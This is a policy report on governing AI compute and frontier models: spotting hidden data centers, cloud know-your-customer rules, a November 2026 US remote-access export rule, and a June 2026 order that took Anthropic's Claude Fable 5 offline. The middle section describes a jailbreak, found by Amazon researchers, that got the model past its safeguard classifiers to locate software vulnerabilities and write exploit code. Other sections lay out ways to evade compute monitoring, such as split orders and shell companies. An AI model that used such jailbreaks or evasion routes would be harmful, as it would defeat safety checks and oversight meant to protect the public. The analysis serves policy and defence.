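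Even when a data center is large and well documented, its building shows only its capacity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other kinds. Thermal images can help show whether a site is running, because the chips and cooling keep it in a narrow temperature range all day. The images cannot show whether the site is training a model or answering customers' questions. Epoch also often does not know which company is using a site.

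### Hiding a large cluster on purpose

Teague and colleagues examined whether a cluster of 100,000 H100s could be hidden on the seabed. Undersea cables could power it, since they already carry far more than 150 MW, and cold water would make cooling easier. In most open coastal waters, currents would disperse the heat, so it would probably not show at the surface. A listening device would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 km to detect it, which usually means inside the other state's territorial waters.

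Maintenance is the main obstacle to hiding a data center underwater. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Technicians fix many such faults by hand, which they couldn't do in a sealed underwater capsule. Construction would also be conspicuous. The researchers estimate that only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay suitable power cables, and most can be tracked by their transponders. They conclude that an underground site, or one disguised as an ordinary industrial building, is a more likely way to cheat.

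A data center disguised as a factory would still need the five to seven towers in the table, or something equivalent. An analyst might see heavy cooling and a large power supply but no obvious product coming out. That would justify a closer look, but it wouldn't be proof, because many real factories also give off a lot of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that monitors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be hard to conceal.

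The number of untraced chips roughly limits how much computing power hidden data centers could have. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a thorough search of ownership records would leave about a million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips produced worldwide unaccounted for. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Either amount would be enough for several clusters of 100,000 chips.

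The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes a competent Chinese effort that began a year before an international agreement, and competent American monitoring. The same shares of today's 20.2 million chips would be about 20,000 to 280,000 chips. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. The range is still useful because it includes clusters large enough to matter for training.

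### What inspectors would add

Inspectors can enter data centers, which matters most at sites a state has already declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes checking that declared computing work is what the state says it is from checking that there is no undeclared work. It proposes six largely independent sources of evidence. The three technical sources are security features in the chips, devices that intercept data between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence.

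The technical methods still need substantial research before they could withstand a determined state. Interviews and whistleblower programs could start sooner. A data center employs or deals with many people who might talk, from researchers to cooling technicians. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would have foreign inspectors use interviews mainly as spot checks on what governments report. How well this works depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

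*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting devices on every cable into and out of a data center to compute a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if the data changes. An auditor could later demand the original data for a chosen period and check whether it matches the hash. The operator could keep its data private until then, but would find it hard to send out the results of secret work unnoticed.

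Monitoring equipment works only at sites that inspectors know about. Whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence could also reveal a hidden site, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. By their count, the draft treaty would monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s, more than 600 times smaller than those satellites can reliably detect. At that size, a treaty would depend mostly on states declaring their chips honestly and on tracking new chips from the factory. If the tracking worked, inspectors would have to search only for chips that were already hidden when the treaty began.

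Barnett considers military sites particularly difficult because even a state that had hidden nothing would have to prove this to its rivals, and it might refuse to let them into bases that house AI chips. He points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. This is good evidence that rivals can agree to inspections, but missiles are much easier to count than chips. Satellite images, studies of power infrastructure and supply chain records might partly replace on-site inspections.

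Barnett thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept such inspections today but might if they feared a race to catastrophe. By then the chips may have spread too widely to find, and nobody knows how much spread would be too much. Barnett therefore wants governments to act early by limiting direct sales to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing power remotely, which would keep most chips in a few large data centers. The drawback for small buyers is that they would depend on a cloud company.

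## Learning who rents the computing power

If small buyers rented computing power instead of owning chips, as Barnett proposes, cloud companies would have most of the information officials want about who uses the chips. Some of the users that worry US officials already rent. iFlyTek, a Chinese speech-recognition company on a US trade blacklist, used Nvidia's A100 chips through cloud providers and other third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. Tang and Tran call cloud access "a path of least resistance" for buyers who can't import chips because of export controls.

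### What a provider knows about a customer

A provider keeps most of its records for ordinary business reasons, because it has to send bills and keep its machines running.

| Record | Why the provider has it | What an official can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details | To open the account and collect the money | Who claims to be renting, and who pays |
| Number and type of chips, start and end times | To calculate the bill | The most computing the customer could have done |
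| Which machines connect to each other | To build the cluster the customer ordered | Whether the chips can work together on one large job |
| Power draw and temperature | To protect the equipment | Whether the chips are busy, and how steadily |
| Amount, timing and destination of network traffic | To run the network and stop attacks | Whether the cluster serves many outside users |

The identity record is the weakest because it contains only what the customer typed in, unless the provider checked it. A customer who wants hundreds of chips for months usually negotiates a contract, so the provider will at least have dealt with a person, though that person may work for a reseller. One company may own the building, another the servers, and a broker may sell time on them. In that case, only the broker has the final user's name. The other companies can't see that far along the chain, a limit Cobbe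 and colleagues call the accountability horizon.

Providers usually cannot read a customer's data and code, or are not allowed to. Contracts and privacy laws restrict them, and many customers encrypt what they store. The H100 also has a "confidential computing" mode that encrypts work in progress, to stop even the machine's operator from reading it. How much providers can still see depends on the service. When a customer rents bare servers and installs their own software, the provider sees little beyond power use and network traffic. A managed training service runs on the provider's software, which may log the size and progress of each job.

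### Telling training from inference

In a large training run, all the chips work on one model and exchange results after every step. The provider sees a fixed block of connected chips running near full power for weeks, with heavy traffic among them and little to the outside. An inference service usually consists of many small groups of chips, each with its own copy of the model. The groups exchange little data with each other, connections arrive constantly from outside, and the load rises and falls with users' daily activity.

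Heim, Fist and colleagues argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that cloud providers largely already hold the non-confidential information that would show whether a job is large-scale training or inference, and how much compute it used.

This is plausible for customers who aren't hiding anything, but some work doesn't fit either pattern. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and then learns from the scored attempts, so much of a training run consists of inference. A company that runs a model over its document archive keeps its chips busy all night with few outside connections, which can look like training. The amount of outside traffic is also a poor clue because text takes up little space. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words). At roughly four bytes each, that is 60 terabytes, which an ordinary 10-gigabit connection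 could deliver in about 13 hours.

A customer who wants to mislead the provider can, for example, generate fake user traffic or split a job among several accounts. The provider's records are therefore better for spotting a customer whose activity doesn't match what they told the provider than for proving what any cluster did.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, but it has no equivalent threshold for inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that needs 10^26 FLOP of training to answer in one pass. A developer might get the same ability from a model trained with 10^24 FLOP by having it reason for longer or try many answers. A cloud provider that correctly classified every job as training or inference would still miss the second model if it reported only large training runs.

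Checking inference customers would be harder than checking training customers, who are few and commit to long jobs. Inference customers make large numbers of small requests, many of them sent by software.

### The case for checking customers

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed KYC for compute, an idea borrowed from banking. Providers would identify customers renting more than a certain amount of compute and report those that posed a high risk.

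Egan and Heim's main argument is that a seller loses control of a chip once it ships, while a provider can limit how much compute a customer rents and end access at any time. A government that relied on providers could therefore aim export controls at particular users and amounts of compute instead of whole countries. Egan and Heim also wanted the threshold to move as technology changed, so that it would cover only the most advanced developers. They acknowledged that the US government would have to build the expertise to run the scheme and bring other countries into it.

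*Governing Through the Cloud* gives cloud providers four roles. As securers, they would protect models and infrastructure from theft. As record-keepers, they would store information about large customers for officials to consult. As verifiers, they would check whether a customer's activity matched what the customer had declared, and as enforcers they would cut off customers who broke the rules. Record-keeping needs the least new technology, while verification depends on classifying computing jobs, which is uncertain. A ban on a type of work also depends on that classification, so it is harder to enforce than a ban on a named company.

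Banking gives reason to expect only modest results from customer checks. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized well under 1% of the criminal money that passed through the financial system. Compute providers would have an easier task in one respect, because they would need to check only customers who rent hundreds of chips, and there are far fewer of those than bank accounts.

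### The American proposal of 2024

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud providers to identify their customers. The rule drew on two presidential orders. Donald Trump signed the first in January 2021 because foreign hackers were renting American servers to disguise their attacks. The second, Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, added a requirement to report foreign customers who trained large models.

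The proposal would have required a provider to collect a foreign customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and to verify the customer's identity. The provider's foreign resellers would have had to do the same. The provider would also have had to tell Commerce when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce could have restricted accounts from particular countries or people.

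Commerce took comments until the end of April 2024, and the Biden administration left office without issuing a final rule. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed the mandate for training reports. The identity checks could have gone ahead under Trump's own order. But in November 2026, when the United States acted against Chinese companies renting chips abroad, it used export controls.

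BIS had tried to involve cloud companies through export controls before. Its unenforced January 2025 rule would have required licenses to export the weights of certain closed models. A cloud company could have been liable for helping a customer who trained such a model and exported it without a license. The company was therefore supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model and, if necessary, apply for a license, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

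A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a know-your-customer (KYC) requirement to its policy on selling H200-class chips to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaces a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of these sales. The recipient must run KYC checks to prevent unauthorized remote access, so officials are relying on companies in China to vet the people who use the chips there.

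### Why renting was not an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already required a license to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, or to its subsidiaries, wherever the chips were going. It reminded exporters of this in guidance dated May 31 (BIS, 2026). A Chinese company needed a license to buy H100s for its own data center in Japan, but it could rent the same H100s from a Japanese operator.

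This gap came from BIS's reading of the law. In January 2009 it issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes this history. BIS understood an export as shipping goods, or sending software or technology, out of the country, whereas someone who uses a distant computer receives only results. BIS applied similar reasoning to foreigners who used software on an American server, as long as they could not download it and received no code or controlled technology.

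### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026. It does not define renting computing power as an export, but it requires a license for some chip exports that would supply rented computing power. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips abroad needs a license if they have "knowledge" that a data center will use them to give certain companies a significant volume of computing power, defined as more than 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP). The rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. The bureau reviews applications case by case.

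Wiley's lawyers think the rule materially narrows the 2009 and 2014 position but does not entirely overturn it. A Japanese operator can still rent a few hundred H100s to a Chinese company without a license under this control.

The capacity of an operator's data centers counts together toward the threshold if the sites form a network that shares resources, balances workloads and replicates data as a unified whole, so the operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer across them. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

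Suppose a Japanese operator owns 2,000 H100s and rents 500 of them, about 7.9 million TPP, to a company based in Shenzhen. If it later offers the same customer another 300, the total rises to about 12.7 million TPP, and the operator needs a license even though the chips arrived legally years ago. The license requirement also applies to a later owner who had no part in the original sale.

In US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and officials can infer it from a company's deliberate avoidance of the facts. An operator that chooses not to ask who owns a customer is taking a risk. The rule also requires data centers, foreign foundries and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership. This amounts to a know-your-customer (KYC) check, but only on whether the customer belongs to a company in a listed country.

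A data center that was already providing this much compute to such companies has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license, or it may "face future export restrictions".

BIS also kept covered chips under control here even when they are inside foreign-made servers, although foreign products with only a small share of American content often fall outside US export rules.

The license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to decide what to show people, because BIS says they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption spares many harmless businesses from licensing, but it makes the operator's work harder. A company that rents thousands of chips to recommend videos could use some of them to train a language model. The operator would have to check the customer's activity or take the customer's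 word that the exemption still applied.

The 12 million figure is the same for all types of work, apart from that exemption. This is sensible because training is hard to tell from inference, but an operator can count chips without seeing what they are running.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

The H100 makes the threshold easier to picture. The power figures are Epoch AI's, for servers that each hold eight chips.

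| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of one H100 | 989 trillion operations per second × 16 bits | 15,824 |
| Chips at the threshold | 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 | 758 |
| Power for the servers | 95 servers × 10.2 kW | 0.97 MW |
| Power for all computing equipment | 14% more | 1.1 MW |
| Combined peak speed | 758 × 989 trillion | 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second |
| Speed at 40% utilization | 0.4 × peak | 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP per second |
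| Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 ÷ (3.0 × 10^17) | 3.3 × 10^7 seconds, or 386 days |

A customer just under the threshold would therefore need a little over a year to train a model at the EU's systemic-risk line, and more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The 40% assumption is reasonable, since Meta reported using 38% to 43% of its H100s' peak speed when it trained its largest Llama 3 model. A provider that doesn't know the utilization could still calculate a ceiling on the customer's training compute by assuming 100%. Even at that rate, reaching the EU line would take 154 days.

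The threshold is less than half the yearly import allowance in BIS's January 2025 rule, which Faegre Drinker (2025) puts at 26.9 million TPP per buyer. It still allows large training runs. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.8 million hours of chip time on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections for the Chinese market. The same amount of chip time would take about five months on 758 H100s. DeepSeek saved computing power partly by using faster 8-bit arithmetic. The 386 days in the table are therefore closer to a cautious estimate than to a minimum.

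Inference needs even fewer chips. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 1.4 terabytes of weights would fit in the memory of three H100 servers. A customer below the threshold could run about 30 copies of the model.

An outside observer has almost no chance of noticing a cluster this small, about a tenth of the size at which satellite searches become reliable. With newer chips, the same capacity would need even less power, about 0.65 MW at the ratio of power to computing speed that Epoch gives for Colossus 2. The cluster may not have its own building, since it would take up about 1% of a 100 MW data center. In the EU, the operator of a separate site this size would have to report its energy use, but the report would not name its customers.

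Export records might show that a building received the chips. To learn who rented them, a state would need the operator's or a reseller's records.

### Objections and first reactions

A Chinese company could rent through a shell company in another country. The rule covers subsidiaries and indirect access, so an operator can't legally supply a customer it knows to be a front, but the rule doesn't help it detect a front whose paperwork shows no Chinese owner. Payments may reveal more than ownership papers. Even at $2 per chip-hour, 758 chips would cost about $13 million a year, which should raise questions if the customer is a new company with no products. Banks look for the same mismatch between a client's spending and its apparent business. An operator with empty servers has less incentive to question such a customer.

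Splitting an order would be simpler. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of three unrelated operators, for a total of 2,100, and stay below the threshold at each. If it connected the clusters for one training run, BIS might argue that they were linked data centers, but the company could run separate experiments or inference without connecting them. No operator would know about the other two, and no one has to apply for a license for an order below the threshold. To add up the total, a state would need regular reports from all the operators, as in the record-keeping role that Heim, Fist and colleagues proposed.

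Many operators are also foreign companies, and US officials cannot simply demand their customer lists. BIS responds that the condition applies to the chip wherever it goes, and that operators will want more chips. It can also put a company on the Entity List, which restricts its access to American goods. BIS has threatened import restrictions and new license requirements against countries that tolerate evasion. These threats should influence a cloud company that depends on Nvidia, but they would have little effect on one that runs Huawei chips or smuggled Nvidia chips.

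Officials can reach the operators of data centers in the United States, but the new control apparently doesn't apply there. BIS's regulations define an in-country transfer as one within a foreign country, so a chip that stays in Virginia never triggers the license requirement. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives has passed, aims to bring some foreign use of American data centers under export controls. According to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, the bill still needed the Senate's approval and the president's signature, and cloud companies would probably need more thorough customer checks and records of individual transactions.

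Lost business is the industry's most obvious concern. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* argues that the Remote Access Security Act and a related bill would probably hold back AI development in the United States as well as in adversary countries. Chinese customers help pay for data centers, and the cost of checking ownership applies to every customer who might be Chinese. The threshold, the recommender exemption and the option of a license limit the damage, although operators cannot know how readily BIS will grant licenses.

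This rule raises fewer privacy concerns than broader proposals, because an operator can check a customer's parent company and count its chips without reading any data. Ansari points out that inspecting individual inference requests directly affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not, and that the law on such inspection is underdeveloped.

The first reactions to the rule have come mainly from lawyers. Morrison Foerster said that some of the changes were unexpected and would have major implications for a broad set of industries. It objected in particular to BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier deals in which Chinese companies rented chips remotely, calling them "significant but contestable". Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have good reason to worry about those statements. The firm also urged companies to comment on the threshold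 and on how BIS adds up linked sites. The rule's preamble leaves some doubt about whether each customer is counted separately, because it refers to supplying "companies" in one place and "an entity" in another. If each customer has its own allowance, ten unrelated Chinese companies could together rent almost 7,600 H100s from one data center without a license.

There are also questions about who wrote the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Authorship matters because BIS has to interpret the text and decide on the applications.

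Johnson reports that BIS also issued the rule without first asking for comments, using its authority under a 2018 export control law. Companies can comment until January 19, 2027, which leaves BIS 29 days to respond before existing operators need their licenses.

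## Acting on a model while its developer still holds the weights

An operator that rents out 700 chips seldom knows what its customer does with them. A developer that runs its own model knows much more, because every request and answer passes through its systems. It has an account for each customer and can stop answering any of them.

A closed model is the easiest part of the AI supply chain to stop, because an official has to reach only one company. That company can close an account, block a kind of request or switch the model off. Customers have no copy of their own to keep running, as many would if the developer had published the weights.

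The United States used this power in June 2026. Within hours, the model went offline for everyone, including the Americans whom the order did not cover.

### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organizations for defensive cybersecurity. The safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling preparation for a cyberattack.

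Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report, and the Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12.

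It was an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a license for something. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public comment. BIS had used them before to block sales of advanced chips to China. This one required a license before any export or transfer of the two models, including to any foreign person anywhere, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Access by Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States required a license too. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its older models stayed available.

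On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter that exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5 but did not mention Fable 5. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, citing BIS's evaluation of the risks they now presented (quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Users got Fable 5 back on July 1, after 19 days. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless coding requests.

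The administration and Anthropic never agreed on how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused. He described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic called the finding narrow and reported that eight other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 and its own much cheaper Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If these tests are right, the shutdown kept very little from attackers, but Anthropic ran them itself and had an interest in the result.

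*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two standards a government could use to justify such an order. It could restrict a model only if the model adds to what an adversary can already do, which is the standard Anthropic assumes in its defense. Or it could restrict any model with a dangerous ability, regardless of what else is available. The broader standard has a serious argument for it, since nobody can recall an ability once it has spread. It is also much easier to administer, so Hoefer expects agencies to favor it. Commerce never published which standard it used.

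### Why the order hit everyone

A developer's information about its users is a poor guide to their nationality. For export purposes, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. A Canadian in California on a work visa counts as a foreign person and an American in Toronto does not, so neither an internet address nor a billing address is enough to tell.

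Many users also have no account with the developer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns companies that their internal tools and automated agents may send requests to a restricted model on behalf of foreign staff. Anthropic would see only the company's account. The employer knows its workers' nationalities, but Anthropic had no time to collect that information from every customer.

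One such employer, Legion LegalTech, sued over the order on June 23. The San Jose company makes legal software, relied on Anthropic's models and had Canadian developers working from Canada. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (Stanciuc (2026), in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*).

The second letter was easier to follow because it specified whom Anthropic could serve. A developer can check a customer against a short list far more easily than it can sort the public by citizenship. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government similarly asked OpenAI that month to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first. The drawback with this approach is that officials choose which companies get the best models.

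The order stopped these two models, but customers could use others. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, the next day and advertised its borderless access. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, treat this as a response to the order. No one can build a model in a day, so the order can have affected only the timing and marketing of the release. They are more convincing when they argue that foreign governments and businesses now see American AI as something they could lose access to overnight.

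They also claim that a ban on foreign nationals locks most engineers at American labs out of their own models, since up to 70% of technical staff are foreign-born. That overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents. Still, as Rozenshtein notes, the ban may have locked out some of the people needed to fix the jailbreak.

### Whether access is an export

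Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the second ground some factual basis, but can find no precedent for using that ground to require a license for every foreign person in the world.

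Both grounds assume that Anthropic was exporting something. Rozenshtein separates three things the government might have meant to control:

- **The weights.** These fit export law best. But they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on them would reach only foreign employees who can handle them.
- **Particular outputs**, such as working attack code. Export law covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which could include some of a model's answers. That would not obviously justify blocking all the harmless ones.
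- **Any access to the running model.** The letter seems to have meant this, and it has the weakest legal support.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes the fullest case against the government's reading. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country only if it involves a "release" of technology or source code. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets a reply but doesn't see the weights, the architecture or the code. BIS itself wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release.

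Commerce could argue that access to a model begins to look like a transfer of it if users can extract its abilities through distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. An engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from the compiled program that a customer runs, yet the regulations expressly do not treat sharing the compiled program with a foreigner in the United States as an export. This is a good argument about the existing rules but a weaker one about what the rules should be, since developers treat distillation as a practical threat.

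BIS's own advisory opinions on remote access also count against the letter, which departed from them. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would be unnecessary if BIS already had the power.

Legion dropped its suit after access returned, and no court settled the matter. One of its lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said that "every company building on American AI faces the same threat of arbitrary disruption" (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). BIS's November rule on remote computing regulates the chips in a data center and leaves open whether a hosted model's answers are exports. Commerce could send another letter, and the developer that received it would have to decide how fast to comply before any judge had ruled.

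### Closed weights on the export list

For a time, the United States had a public export category for model weights. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *AI Diffusion Rule* created Export Control Classification Number 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and extended it to some weights produced abroad. In May 2025, before the compliance date, the head of BIS told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

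Morrison Foerster reports that 4E091 stayed in the regulations until BIS formally removed it on November 19, 2026, although many people, including Rozenshtein, had already described the rule as rescinded. The category was therefore still in place, but unenforced, when Commerce wrote to Anthropic. It would not have helped much, because customers never received any weights.

A control on weights matters more when a developer wants to install its model in a foreign data center or sell a copy to a foreign company. Now that 4E091 is gone, no published category specifically covers closed weights. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could set technical criteria for models of concern and publish a control under a temporary classification it keeps for new technologies. Developers would know in advance which models need a license.

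### What officials learn before release

A government that first learns of a model's dangerous ability after launch has few options besides a shutdown, so several laws require developers to report earlier. Most of the details below about the state laws and the EU come from *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026).

| | Which models | Around release | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
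| EU AI Act | General-purpose models presumed to pose systemic risk, above 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the European Commission; a detailed report on risks and tests | Reports of serious incidents; an updated report if abilities change materially |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier models, above 10^26 FLOP | A public transparency report | Critical safety incidents within 15 days; quarterly summaries on internal use |
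| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier models developed, deployed or operating in New York | A public transparency report; registration of large developers, renewed every two years | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours; quarterly summaries on internal use |
| US federal government | Models whose developers volunteer | A 30-day cybersecurity review | No general duty |

Both state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in 2027. China requires a security assessment and a filing before any public launch. By the end of 2025, more than 700 generative models had gone through that process, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser.

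The federal review comes from an executive order issued on June 2, 2026, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The order disclaimed mandatory licensing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, already tests models before release under agreements with the major developers. CAISI's researchers examined Anthropic's old and new safeguards and, by the company's account, agreed that they were extremely strong.

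After the shutdown, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and staff to work alongside the testers. It also began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating jailbreaks. Ratings would depend on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it needs and how easily others could find it. The Amazon finding would presumably score low on the first two.

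Testing a model before release lets officials learn about it while they can still act on what they find, which matters most when the developer plans to publish the weights. Hoefer observes that the American system lacks a published standard connecting test results to restrictions. A developer can cooperate fully and still not know what finding would lead to an order. An ethics watchdog has sued for records of what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models (Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*).

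### Training compute as a first filter

The EU and California decide which developers must report largely by counting training FLOP. This is more practical than any test of ability because a developer can calculate the count before training starts. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed reaches 10^25 FLOP in about three days and 10^26 in about a month. Under the AI Act, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will.

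Critics object that training compute is becoming a worse measure of what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. At 40% utilization, the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU threshold, yet DeepSeek reported the model as comparable to the leading closed models of late 2024. Distillation further reduces the computing power needed, since the copier doesn't have to repeat the original developer's work. A model can also gain ability after training by reasoning for longer, as in Ansari's example.

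A fixed threshold will also cover too many models over time. As chips get cheaper, ordinary commercial models will cross 10^25 FLOP, and their developers will have to file reports on systems far behind the frontier.

Defenders answer that the threshold only decides whom to look at first. Someone then has to test the model, which is slow and needs scarce experts. Hoefer doubts that agencies have the technical capacity to judge whether a frontier model adds to an adversary's options, which is a reason to keep the list of models short. The AI Act also allows for mistakes in both directions, since a developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it.

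The defense of 10^25 FLOP as a filter holds for reporting duties, where a false alarm creates some paperwork and officials can correct a miss, but it would not justify a ban, because training a model with that much compute is not in itself evidence that the model is dangerous. The filter will also miss more models over time unless officials use their power to designate models below the threshold, and they need some other way to learn about those models.

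### Models that stay inside the company

A company can train a powerful model and use it only in-house. Kwon and Casper examined how the two state laws, the EU's rules and a proposed US Senate bill treat such use. They worry that internal models often have fewer safeguards and more power than public ones. Companies may use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and let them read private code, launch training runs or direct other AI systems. Anthropic's chief executive said in 2025 that AI was writing about 90% of the company's code.

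The first problem is scope. California and New York require a risk review when a developer uses a model "extensively" within the company, but neither law defines the word. The Senate bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so its ban on non-compliant deployment would not cover a model used only internally.

Timing is also a problem. Suppose a company assesses a model in January and then trains it a little further every day through February. By March the model may have very different abilities, although each change was too small to report. The company itself decides which changes are large enough to report. Quarterly reports will eventually cover the new abilities, but only in summary, without the underlying test data.

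The hardest problem is that officials can't ask about a model they don't know exists. Once a model is public, user complaints and researchers' tests provide evidence that the developer does not control, but there is no such evidence for an internal model. The Senate bill would let officials demand code, training data and weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. New York's registry lists developers but not the models each is running. In the EU, the most detailed reports are due only when a company places a model on the market, so for an internal model regulators mostly receive a high-level description of its safety procedures.

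Employees may be the best source of information. California protects certain staff who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for concerns, while New York's law has no equivalent. Kwon and Casper compare AI with nuclear power, where federal inspectors work on-site with access to monitoring data. Inspecting AI developers this way would require secure facilities and technically skilled inspectors, and companies reasonably worry about leaks. But nuclear operators and drug companies are inspected even though they have trade secrets, which weakens the claim that such secrets make inspection impossible.

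The June 12 order restricted internal use almost by accident, by barring Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models. It could do so only because Anthropic had already announced them.

### What a developer can report about its customers

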